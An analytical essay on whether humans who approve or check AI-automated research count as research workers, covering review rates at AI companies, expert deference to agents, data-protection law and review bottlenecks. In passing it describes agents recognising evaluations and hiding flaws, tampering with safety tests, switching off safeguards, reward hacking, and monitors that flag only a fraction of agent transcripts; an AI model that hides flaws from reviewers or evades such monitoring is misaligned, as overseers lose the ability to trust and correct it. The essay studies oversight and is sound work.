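Neither effect may carry over to AI agents, which have no careers to protect and pay no taxes. But agents may still respond to being watched. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being evaluated and to change their behavior. Agents that expect a review could produce work with fewer flaws, or they could hide the flaws better. Either way, the effect comes from expecting a review. A company could produce it by telling its agents that a reviewer exists, and it would fade if the agents learned that the reviewer never rejected anything. If a person improves research only in this way, their position is useful, but they aren't doing research.

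An approver who can't judge research herself can still make acceptance depend on its soundness by demanding evidence. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss who can't tell good projects from bad ones may still be able to use her veto to get information. She can refuse to sign until her subordinate shows that his proposal isn't harmful, if he has proof she can confirm. Similarly, an approver of AI research who can't follow a proof could insist on a certificate from the proof checker Lean, or refuse to accept an experiment until a second team has repeated it. Choosing the right evidence to demand is research work. But if the demand becomes a fixed rule that software can enforce, the company can apply it without her.

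Another reply is that a nominal approver can still stop things. Suppose an engineer discovers that an agent has tampered with a safety test and phones the person whose signature the next training run needs. That person hasn't read a page in months but refuses to sign, and the run doesn't start. The approver had real power to withhold authorization, but the engineer did the checking. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, formal authority has no effect while its holder is uninformed, so its value depends on someone bringing the information. A regulator worried about control has good reason to want such an approver in place, but a forecaster counting research labor should count the engineer.

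Companies and journals may also need someone to answer for the result if it turns out to be wrong. Making someone answerable reduces errors only if the prospect of blame leads the approver to check, in which case it is the checking that counts. People also disagree about how much responsibility a nominal approver can carry. Bodkin and colleagues would hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, however much AI did. Aghion and Tirole describe a view gaining ground among lawyers in the 1990s that directors and parent companies should be more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real control. On that view, a person who signs 10,000 AI results a month would bear less responsibility for each one than a person who signs ten. Under either view, being responsible for a result doesn't make someone a researcher.

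The reply that rare catches can justify a reviewer's salary is much better. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 results, of which 2,000 are flawed, and rejects 2 flawed ones and no sound ones. The error rate among approved work falls only from 20 percent to 19.98 percent, but if one of the two would have ruined a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, rejecting it saved many times the reviewer's salary. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws that reach a trained model may never be detected, and that fixing them is expensive because the company has to train the model again. The formula understates this reviewer's value because it counts every flaw equally.

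This person is a research worker and not a rubber-stamp reviewer, since flawed work is slightly less likely to get past them than sound work. The example therefore leaves the argument intact but reduces the number of people it applies to. One famous catch isn't enough to show that a reviewer counts as a research worker, because someone who rejected 10 of the 10,000 results at random would also reject 2 flawed ones on average, along with 8 sound ones that people wouldn't talk about.

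The fourth premise therefore holds if "research" means finding things out and making sure they are right, but not if it means everything an AI company needs to operate. Companies also need people who can refuse approval and people who can be sued. How often real reviewers catch flawed AI work is the next question, and it has to be measured.

### Approval that a rule requires

Some proposals, including a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, require human approval before AI systems improve themselves. Such a rule can give someone formal authority but not the knowledge to use it. A company could meet the wording of the requirement by having someone sign off without reading anything. Bodkin and colleagues argue that meaningful compliance requires people who understand the work, and they propose auditing that understanding.

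Six AI companies recently accepted new requirements of this kind. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. On December 3, the White House announced deadlines. The companies have until December 31 to set up internal teams and engage outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

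The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything. Even a diligent auditor might not count as research labor, because monitoring whether a model is safe is a different job from checking whether the research that produced it is sound. The two jobs overlap when, for example, an auditor finds that a faulty experiment made a model look safer than it is. Where they don't, an AI company could have excellent auditors and no human research workers. Cotra's removal test wouldn't measure the auditors' contribution, since it removes only the company's technical staff.

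### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Lawyers have faced a similar problem with computerized decisions about loans, benefits and jobs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank might try to avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal the computer generates. Under European guidance, the decision is still solely automated if the employee routinely applies the computer's output without influencing the result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends looking at the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

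Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose main provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, sets out more detailed requirements. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, have suitable training, take the relevant data into account and act before the decision takes effect. They must do this for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, and neither is having designed the system.

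In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement. The manager's involvement presumably wouldn't be meaningful if they sent a warning every time the system raised a flag.

The Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A rubber-stamp reviewer has that opportunity but never uses it, so the reviewer's decisions would not count as entirely automated under this test. They would still count as entirely automated under the ordinary test, which requires real involvement. The looser test resembles the literal wording of complete handoff, under which any human authorization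 means the handoff is not complete.

The ordinary test is a useful precedent because it shows that legislators can refuse to count a token human. But it can't be copied unchanged into a definition of automated AI research.

The law protects individuals, each of whom is entitled to have someone consider their own case. Under the ICO's guidance, decisions that nobody checked would have no meaningful human involvement. That reason for checking every case doesn't apply to research results, and checking a sample can be a sensible way to verify them. Suppose the careful checker looks at only 10 of the 100 results. On average they remove 1.6 of the 20 flawed ones, and the error rate among approved results is still about 19 percent. But if the sample shows that an agent has been mishandling a dataset, the team can fix the cause and improve the other 90 too.

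The legal test also concerns the conditions of the review, while the formula concerns its results. A reviewer with training, authority, time and all the relevant data would probably satisfy the ICO, but they would add no verification if AI research had become so difficult for them that they rejected flawed and sound work equally often. This problem may be rare with loan applications, but it is serious for research at the edge of what anyone understands.

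The law also does not classify the people involved. When a decision is solely automated, the affected person gains safeguards, such as the right to contest it and to obtain human intervention. No court needs to decide whether the reviewer is doing the bank's lending work.

Finally, the test is hard to apply even in its own field. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The more detailed criteria are also provisional, because the ICO issued the update to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) for consultation.

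### How long to wait after removing the checkers

The removal test seems to avoid these difficulties because it requires no judgment about whether anyone's involvement is meaningful. But when the checkers are careful, its result can depend on how long one waits after removing them.

In the original example, the careful checker approves 76 of every 100 results. If the checker leaves and the company accepts everything, the number of accepted results immediately rises by 32 percent, even if the AI works no faster. Accepted sound results increase from 72 to 80, but accepted flawed ones increase from 4 to 20. Until someone discovers the flaws, the flawed results are counted as progress. Benchmark scores are harder to inflate than a count of accepted results, but they respond late, because a mistake in the training data can't lower a model's score until the company has trained the model. Chan and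 colleagues propose tracking how many defects turn up and how long they take to discover, which Bodkin and colleagues note are lagging indicators.

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a month with careful checkers. Without checkers, it makes 120 in the first month because nothing waits for review. Hidden errors from each month then slow later work, so progress falls by 5 units every month. The last column applies Cotra's 25 percent line.

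| Month after the checkers leave | Progress that month (100 with checkers) | Result of the removal test for that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Research is faster without the checkers |
| 5 | 100 | No difference |
| 9 | 80 | 20% slower, so fully automated |
| 12 | 65 | 35% slower, so not fully automated |

The average over the whole year is 92.5 units, a slowdown of only 7.5 percent, so the laboratory would count as fully automated on its annual figures even though its progress in the last month was well below the threshold. Cotra's definition refers to the rate of progress but doesn't specify the period over which to measure it.

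If a laboratory removes a rubber-stamp reviewer, it keeps whatever time it saves, because that reviewer was not catching errors. Removing a careful checker could look the same in the first month. The difference appears only when errors the checker would have caught start to spoil later work.

This favors waiting at least until the laboratory has trained and tested a new model on research that nobody checked. But the AI would keep improving during a longer wait. Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months, so a year-long test would span about three doublings. The agents at the end might find and repair errors left by earlier agents, in which case the checkers were less necessary than they appear at month 12. They might also build on those errors faster than before. A year-long test would therefore measure the combined effect of removing the checkers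 and upgrading the AI, and the two would be difficult to separate.

Some of the problems that checkers prevent may not show up as a slowdown in any period. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that people who rely on AI's work can either check everything, which slows progress, or stop checking, which gives AI systems the power to take over. Under the removal test, stopping could look better month after month.

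## How much do human checkers of AI work catch?

A person can stop a flawed piece of research only if they examine it and notice the flaw. Even then, a laboratory could manage without that person if an AI reviewer would have noticed the same flaw. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 flawed results and AI reviewers catch 700 of them. People examine 30 of the other 300 and spot the flaw in half of those, so they stop 15, or 5 percent of what the AI reviewers missed. With the same skill and enough time to examine all 300, they would stop 150.

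Companies and researchers have published figures relevant to each of these steps, but the figures come from different kinds of work, so readers can't simply multiply them together.

### How much people look at

The best-documented figures come from safety monitoring. At Anthropic, AI monitors read transcripts of what the company's agents have done and flag behavior that may be harmful. Pistillo and colleagues report that the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but the monitors flag one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

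Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions went to further review. That is a much larger share than Anthropic's, but the difference isn't a sound basis for ranking the companies, because each one decides for itself what counts as a session and when to escalate it.

People may still see most of what matters despite reviewing such small shares, because software filters the flags and AI summarizes them before a transcript reaches a person at Anthropic. Suppose a week's 100,000 flags include 40 serious incidents. If the filter puts all 40 among the 50 that people review, they see every one. If it picked transcripts at random, they would see about one serious incident a year. It is unknown where Anthropic falls between these extremes, because the company "did not run extensive evaluations" of the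 summaries or of the human review that follows.

Unlike the careful checker in the earlier examples, people who review a monitor's flags can dismiss false alarms but can't catch anything it failed to flag unless they also sample the unflagged transcripts. Dismissing false alarms may be most of their work. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, AI auditors caught about 98 percent of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) in agents' logs, but raised some 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A reviewer would have to dismiss three in every five flags. That is real verification of the auditors' work, but it doesn't catch the roughly 2 percent of cases the auditors missed.

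Coverage can be low even when checkers have every reason to read closely. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, a tiny number compared with Anthropic's weekly volume. But many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. METR's team gave much of the analysis to AI and spent around $400,000 on it, but worried about whether the AI's account of the other agents was true.

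All of this concerns misbehavior, such as an agent switching off a safeguard. Someone reviewing flags for misbehavior doesn't check whether an experiment used the right baseline or whether a gain on a small model will hold up on a large one. Even if Anthropic had a researcher read every analysis before it influenced a training run, none of that reading would appear among the 50 transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues note that the public data on review mainly covers monitoring.

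The units also differ, because one research result may draw on hundreds of agent sessions. A person can check the result by reading the ten-page write-up and rerunning the main experiment, without opening any transcripts. So the share of research results that people check could be far higher than one in a million. But some flaws are visible only in the transcripts. If an agent tried 40 settings and wrote up only the one that happened to work, the write-up may look sound.

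For research code, Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code and has described the steps by which organizations adopt AI. He places Anthropic on the third step, where automatic reviews check the code and people manage "by exception only", and sees it moving toward the fourth. People who manage by exception look when something appears to have gone wrong. This can work well for code that crashes, but it works badly for a mistake that inflates a result, because nothing prompts anyone to look.

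### Experts working with an agent

It is harder to measure how well people judge the AI work they do look at, because a high approval rate may only mean that the work was good. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial at Anthropic that avoids this problem. The 50 participants practiced causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with whether one thing caused another. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an advisory service for its members. With the help of Claude Code, they had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or closing it.

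In making their estimate, they faced four choices with no single right answer, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. They could adjust for existing differences between farms or compare how much each group of farms had changed over time. They could include the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the service, and they could weight farms equally or by output.

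For each participant and choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Participants agreed with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if they had ignored it.

By a rough estimate, the agent determined 72 percent of the choices. Suppose participants followed the agent on a share *f* of the choices, whatever it favored, and decided the rest independently. They would still agree with it on half of the rest by chance, so the overall agreement would be *f* + (1 − *f*)/2. Setting this equal to 86 percent gives *f* = 72 percent. This matches the trial's own estimate that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. On the other 28 percent or so of the choices, the participant's decision didn't depend on the agent's preference.

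Many participants may have had no opinion to give up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position on 77 percent of the choices. On 39 percent, the participant never took a position or asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent contradicted them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

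The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the earlier choices had already settled much of the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A checker who sees only the finished recommendation comes in after those choices have been made. KIberblick points out that a review looking for errors wouldn't find the agent's influence, because none of the choices was an error.

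The 86 percent figure measures deference on questions where both answers were defensible, not the share of flawed work that experts approve. A participant who saw no strong reason to prefer either measure of productivity lost little by taking the agent's suggestion, and might still have objected to a plain mistake. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants were new to the subject of farm productivity, and nearly a third had no more than two years of experience in analysis. Experts reviewing work in their own specialty could well defer less.

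The agent also argued for one side more firmly than it might in ordinary use. But agents have preferences even when no one assigns them. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs. If ten laboratories each have a person approve analyses from that agent, the ten approvals may amount to little more than one opinion.

Asking the checkers would not help much either. When participants explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If a company surveys its staff on how independently they review AI work, they are therefore likely to overestimate their independence in good faith.

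IT之家 reports that the experts did worse without AI, with serious flaws in method or code in 55 percent of analyses and a median time of 90 minutes. With AI, 6 percent had such flaws and the median was 65 minutes. We can't tell whether the remaining human involvement contributed to that low error rate without knowing how often the agent makes serious mistakes by itself. If the agent's own rate were 20 percent, the experts would have removed 70 percent of its flawed analyses, but if it were 6 percent, they would have removed none.

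### When the advice is bad

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares clinicians who received good or poor AI advice with clinicians who received none. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the cases were hard enough that unaided clinicians chose a variety of treatment plans. In one version of the experiment, the AI listed treatment options to consider. When the options were good, 57.2 percent of clinicians with the advice chose one of them, compared with 29.7 percent of those without it. When the options were poor, the shares were 17.8 percent and 1.8 percent.

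Good advice changed about 28 of every 100 decisions, and poor advice changed 16. The clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, so they were doing some verification. But more than one in six chose a poor plan when the AI recommended it, though almost nobody would have chosen that plan unaided. In another version, the AI listed options to avoid. When the list wrongly included a high-quality plan, the share of clinicians choosing that plan fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

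Treating a patient differs from reviewing an experiment, and these clinicians were choosing between plans, not approving or rejecting one. A checker of AI research may have more time and can sometimes run a test that a doctor can't. But the options in the clinicians' experiment differed in quality, unlike those in the Anthropic trial. On this evidence, it would be wrong to describe experts who work with AI as rubber stamps or to assume that they reliably resist bad advice.

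### Review of AI-written code

Software projects keep records of who proposed each change, who commented on it and whether anyone later undid it. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for code that automated systems contributed through "automated fleet accounts".

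A falling comment rate could mean that reviewers are overwhelmed, but it could also have other causes. A reviewer who used to write 10 comments on 1,000 lines of code and now writes 10 on 4,000 lines may be missing 30 problems they would once have caught. But AI may instead be writing cleaner code that deserves fewer comments, or wordier code that spreads the same number of problems over more lines. An automated reviewer may also have dealt with the obvious problems before any person saw the code. The gap for automated accounts may exist because those accounts mostly make routine updates. The falling rate shows that each line gets less visible attention from people, but it doesn't measure how many flaws they catch.

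Reviewers may also be getting worse at the job. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, the skills a checker needs. These developers were learning something new, so the result may not apply to senior engineers reviewing a system they built themselves. Over a few years, though, more and more reviewers will have learned their systems with AI's help.

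The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share later reverted didn't rise.

One reading is that reviewers faced twice as many changes and still kept bad ones out about as well as before. The other is that the reversion rate has little to do with review. The careful checker in the earlier example cut the error rate from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If the AI improves until only 5 percent of its results are flawed, a reviewer who approves everything will leave the same error rate, and the number of reversions would look the same.

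Reversions also undercount flaws. Teams often fix small bugs with a further change instead of undoing the original one, and they can't revert a change because of a flaw they haven't found. The result from He and colleagues does rule out a large increase in the share of changes so bad that people soon had to undo them. Since output doubled, a steady share still means about twice as many reversions in total.

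Override rates, the share of AI work that people reject or correct, have the same ambiguity. Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less often for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges these sessions, and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. Claude has almost certainly improved a great deal, but corrections would also fall if people were paying less attention, and a mistake that neither the user nor the judge noticed would count as a success.

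### Whether AI could do the checking

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its codebase before the change can be merged. When the company tested the reviewer on past work, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The company's engineers had let all of these bugs through.

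That result is easy to overread. It comes entirely from bugs that people missed, and so leaves out every bug that they caught. Suppose a codebase had 100 serious bugs, of which engineers caught 80 and the other 20 caused incidents. The automated reviewer would have caught about 7 of the 20. How it compares with the engineers depends on what it would have done with the 80:

| Of the 80 bugs that people caught, the AI reviewer would catch | Total the AI reviewer would catch alone | Bugs that only people would catch |
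|---|---|---|
| 76 | 83 | 4 |
| 60 | 67 | 20 |
| 40 | 47 | 40 |

Replacing the company's human reviewers with the AI reviewer would let fewer bugs through in the top row, but in the bottom row it would more than double the number, from 20 to 53. The published "third" is compatible with all three rows. It also doesn't include how many sound changes the reviewer would have blocked. In this test, Claude was mostly finding human engineers' mistakes, and it might do worse at reviewing its own code.

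*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in The Economist that offers a similar comparison for whole research papers. The article covers APE, a project in which AI agents write economics papers. An AI verifier checked 1,000 of these papers and found at least one severe error in 842. The Economist also had the research-verification firm Refine examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Refine used several AI models and a brief human check for serious errors, and found at least one grave error in about one paper in ten.

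Editors and referees, who are among a discipline's most careful checkers, had reviewed all 100 journal papers, and evidently missed grave errors in about a tenth of those they accepted. Their catch rate can't be calculated from this, because nobody counted the flawed papers that they rejected or made the authors fix. The 84 percent and the 10 percent also aren't directly comparable, because the two exercises used different methods. Still, the results suggest that AI can find many errors that expert readers miss, and that AI-written research still contains many errors to find.

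However, finding an error involves suspecting it as well as confirming it. The Economist describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University on papers in economic theory. He found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but "does not yet reliably substitute for the human judgment" needed to suspect one. If a person reads a proof, points to line 14 and has AI confirm that it fails, that person is still a checker and the catch depends on them, even if the rest of the review was automatic.

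Judging which research is worth doing seems harder still for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between proposals for AI safety research in 92 pairs and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. A model that guessed would average 50 percent, but with only 92 pairs it would score anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent in 95 tests out of 100, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from a guesser.

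Later models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored close to chance and one scored below it. These models are much stronger than their predecessors at mathematics and coding, so they haven't learned to recognize whatever the experts were responding to simply by becoming more capable. The experts' labels may also be partly wrong or reflect the fashions of a small field, since humans' own 77 percent leaves a good deal of disagreement.

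TASTE is more relevant to directing research than to checking it, because the models were choosing what to work on. Its results are a reason to think that people still help set the direction of research, but they provide little evidence that a laboratory would need human checkers once AI also sets that direction.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026) are concerned with errors that human judges find hard to see in automated alignment research, which is AI-run work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For example, an experiment may run correctly and be clearly written up but measure something nobody cares about. If experts can't see a type of error, they will catch almost none of those errors, however long they spend checking. Comparing AI reviewers with expert opinion won't reveal the errors either, because an AI reviewer that approves the flawed work will agree with the experts and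 get full marks.

### How much of this is real verification

No single percentage is defensible for AI research as a whole. The closest comes from the Anthropic trial, where 28 percent of analytical choices didn't depend on what the agent favored. That figure measures independence on judgment calls, which verification requires, but an independent reviewer can still be wrong. An expert working in their own field with a clear instruction to look for flaws might do considerably better, while someone with hundreds of changes to approve by the end of the day would probably do worse. Roughly, only a minority of people's approvals of an agent's judgment calls look like verification, and most of the rest look like deference, some of it reasonable.

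Human checkers probably catch some outright errors. The clinicians resisted poor advice more than good advice, and He and colleagues found no large increase in bad code after output doubled. This evidence doesn't show whether human review of AI-written code catches most flaws or only a few, but it would be surprising if it caught none. In safety monitoring, people check almost none of the raw activity themselves, so what they catch depends almost entirely on what AI systems select for them to see.

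There are no public figures for how many flawed research results a company's human checkers reject after its AI reviewers have passed them, and this is the number that matters most for the counting rule. Someone could measure it by planting known flaws, as Apollo Research has done with AI monitors, including Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's automatic review of code agents' actions. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review work after the monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. There are also no public figures for how often those people reject sound research, or for what share of research results any person examines.

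Anyone who wants to count only the checkers whose rejections keep bad work out can't yet apply that rule to a real AI company. They can establish that a person approved the work, and sometimes how long the person took, but they have to assume what share of bad work the person catches. Whether the person counts then depends on that assumption.

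## How far does human review limit the speed of automated research?

Human review takes time even when it finds no problems. AI agents that need a reviewer's answer have to wait for it, and the faster the agents work, the larger the share of a project's time they spend waiting.

Suppose a project took 100 days before AI, including 10 days of human review. AI now does the other 90 days of work 100 times as fast, in 0.9 days, but people still need 10 days to review it. The project now takes 10.9 days, and review takes up more than nine tenths of that time, up from one tenth.

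Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967 for programs that run only partly on many processors at once. To derive it for research, let the project's original duration be 1 and the review share be *f*. Review still takes *f*. Everything else used to take 1 − *f*, and at *s* times the speed it takes (1 − *f*)/*s*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives:

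total speedup = 1 / [f + (1 − f)/s]

As *s* grows, (1 − *f*)/*s* shrinks toward zero, so the total speedup can never exceed 1/*f*.

| Review share of the original project | Total speedup when the rest is 100 times faster | Ceiling, however fast the rest becomes | Review share of the new duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.9 | 4 | 97% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 50% |

In the 10 percent case, making the AI another ten times faster would raise the total speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9, while halving the review time would raise it to about 17.

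A checker can therefore set the pace while doing very little of the work. Suppose one person spends the 10 days reviewing and 500 agents spend 0.9 days each on everything else. The agents do 450 days of work in total, so the person accounts for about 2 percent of the working time but 92 percent of the elapsed time.

A reviewer can have that much effect on the pace without being an essential research worker, because the formula doesn't account for what happens during the 10 days. A rubber-stamp reviewer with a long backlog slows the project as much as a careful checker does, but the laboratory could drop the rubber-stamp review and finish in 0.9 days with no loss of quality.

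The share of project time counted as review also includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. If an agent finishes at six on a Friday evening and the reviewer arrives at nine on Monday, a two-hour review adds 65 hours to the project. In that case, a weekend shift would save more time than faster reading, which could save at most two hours.

Review matters less if something else is slow too. Suppose experiments take up 30 percent of the original project and can't go any faster because the laboratory has no more chips. If review takes up another 10 percent, the project can go at most 2.5 times as fast. Removing the review raises that limit only to 3.3 times.

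### More results than people can read

Amdahl's law describes a single project of fixed size. A laboratory with faster AI will probably attempt more projects, and if every result needs its own review, the amount of reviewing grows with the number of results.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week reviewing and need two hours per result. Together they can review 1,500 results a week. If the AI produces 2,000 a week, the backlog grows by 500 a week and reaches 6,000 after 12 weeks, which is four weeks' work for the reviewers. If the AI produced results faster, the backlog would grow faster, but the laboratory would still review only 1,500 a week.

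Anthropic's staff already have far more AI output than they could read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026) reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that in engineering and research, reading one week's output would take 424 hours. Someone who read for 30 hours a week would get through about 7 percent of it. Much of this text doesn't need checking, but people still have to choose what to look at.

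A laboratory that wants to use more than 1,500 results a week can hire more reviewers, check only a sample, have AI screen the results first, or let its reviewers read less carefully.

Hiring more reviewers keeps the standard of review but soon becomes impractical. Checking 150,000 results a week at two hours each would take 10,000 reviewers, nearly three times Anthropic's entire staff. Extra reviewers also don't speed up research in which each step depends on the last. If each of ten experiments needs a two-hour review before the next can start, the reviews take 20 hours in total, no matter how many reviewers are available.

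With a 1 percent sample, the original 100 reviewers can cover 150,000 results a week. If 5 percent of the results are flawed and the reviewers recognize every flaw they see, they will find about 75 flawed results among the 1,500 they read, which is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point. If the laboratory holds back an agent's whole output when its sample looks bad, acceptance depends on soundness even for results that nobody read. But the review has no effect on acceptance if the laboratory releases everything regardless of what the sample shows. Sampling also gives poor protection against rare disasters, because the reviewers have only a 1 in 100 chance of seeing the one result that would ruin a training run.

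AI screening directs people's attention to the results most likely to be wrong. Of the 150,000 results, 7,500 are flawed. Suppose an AI reviewer picks out the 1,500 most suspicious, of which 1,200 are flawed. Human reviewers with a catch rate of 80 percent would reject 960 flawed results, compared with 60 in a random sample of the same size. Most of this gain comes from the AI's screening, because the laboratory could have rejected all 1,500 automatically and stopped all 1,200 flawed ones. Compared with automatic rejection, human reviewers who wrongly reject 10 percent of sound work would save 270 sound results but let 240 flawed ones through. People who always follow the AI reviewer's verdict add nothing, however good the screening is. In either case, no person checks the other 6,300 flawed results.

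Reading less carefully is sometimes sensible. At 12 minutes per result, the 100 reviewers can read 15,000 a week. Even if their catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, they would stop 300 flawed results a week, compared with 60 at two hours per result. If the laboratory is going to use the unreviewed results anyway, the faster review prevents more harm. But reading all 150,000 would leave 72 seconds for each. In that time a person can glance at the summary and a chart, and is unlikely to reject flawed work much more often than sound work.

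A laboratory can easily end up with rubber-stamp review because nobody has to decide on it. Reviewers with a growing backlog will speed up without being told to, whereas hiring more reviewers requires a budget, sampling requires a policy and screening requires software.

### The novelty bottleneck

The amount of checking may have to keep growing with the amount of research, however good AI becomes. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple model in which it does. The model treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. People have to specify what they want, verify what the agents produce, correct errors and break the task into pieces that agents can handle. Each of these has an average cost per decision:

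human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here ν is the novelty fraction, the share of decisions on which an agent can't predict what the person wants. The other three terms are the human effort needed to verify, correct and break up the task. Better agents reduce these four terms, but unless all four reach zero, a task twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. The novelty fraction acts like the fixed share in Amdahl's law.

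One of Liang's simulations shows how people could gradually become checkers. When agents can infer none of what people want, each decision takes 1.05 units of human effort, including 0.05 for checking. When agents can infer 99 percent of it, each decision takes 0.06 units, still including 0.05 for checking. Checking therefore rises from about 5 percent of human effort to more than 80 percent. This happens because Liang assumes that the effort of checking stays constant, so the simulation illustrates that assumption but isn't evidence for it.

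The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang explains what would happen if each were false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many decisions, so effort grows somewhat more slowly than the task |
| Every decision is either novel or routine | The need for people fades gradually, but effort still grows in proportion to the task |
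| Verifying means inspecting the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs can reduce checking to a fixed cost |
| People know what they want beforehand | If they work it out along the way, agents need them more; if AI pursues its own goals, the model doesn't apply |
| Agents don't learn during a task | Effort could grow much more slowly than the task |

Liang thinks learning during a task is the most likely reason the model would fail. But the assumption about inspection matters more in a laboratory where people only check the work. AI specifies, corrects and breaks up the work there, so the only human effort left is checking, which equals *c_v* × *E*.

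Whether that effort must grow with output depends on the purpose of the checking. A random sample of 1,500 results estimates the error rate about as precisely for 15 million results as for 150,000. A laboratory that only wants to know how reliable its agents are can keep the same number of checkers while its output grows a hundredfold. If it wants people to catch individual flaws, Liang is right that they have to inspect some fraction of all results.

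The human effort per decision can also fall very fast. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error. A person has to check its work every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80 percent. If the agent gets 99.9 percent of steps right, a person has to check only every 223 steps. Liang emphasizes that the number of checks still rises in proportion to the length of the task, but the same staff could supervise tasks ten times as long. Liang calls the proportional growth "essentially bookkeeping" because it follows directly from the assumptions. It is compatible with a very rapid fall in the human effort behind each result.

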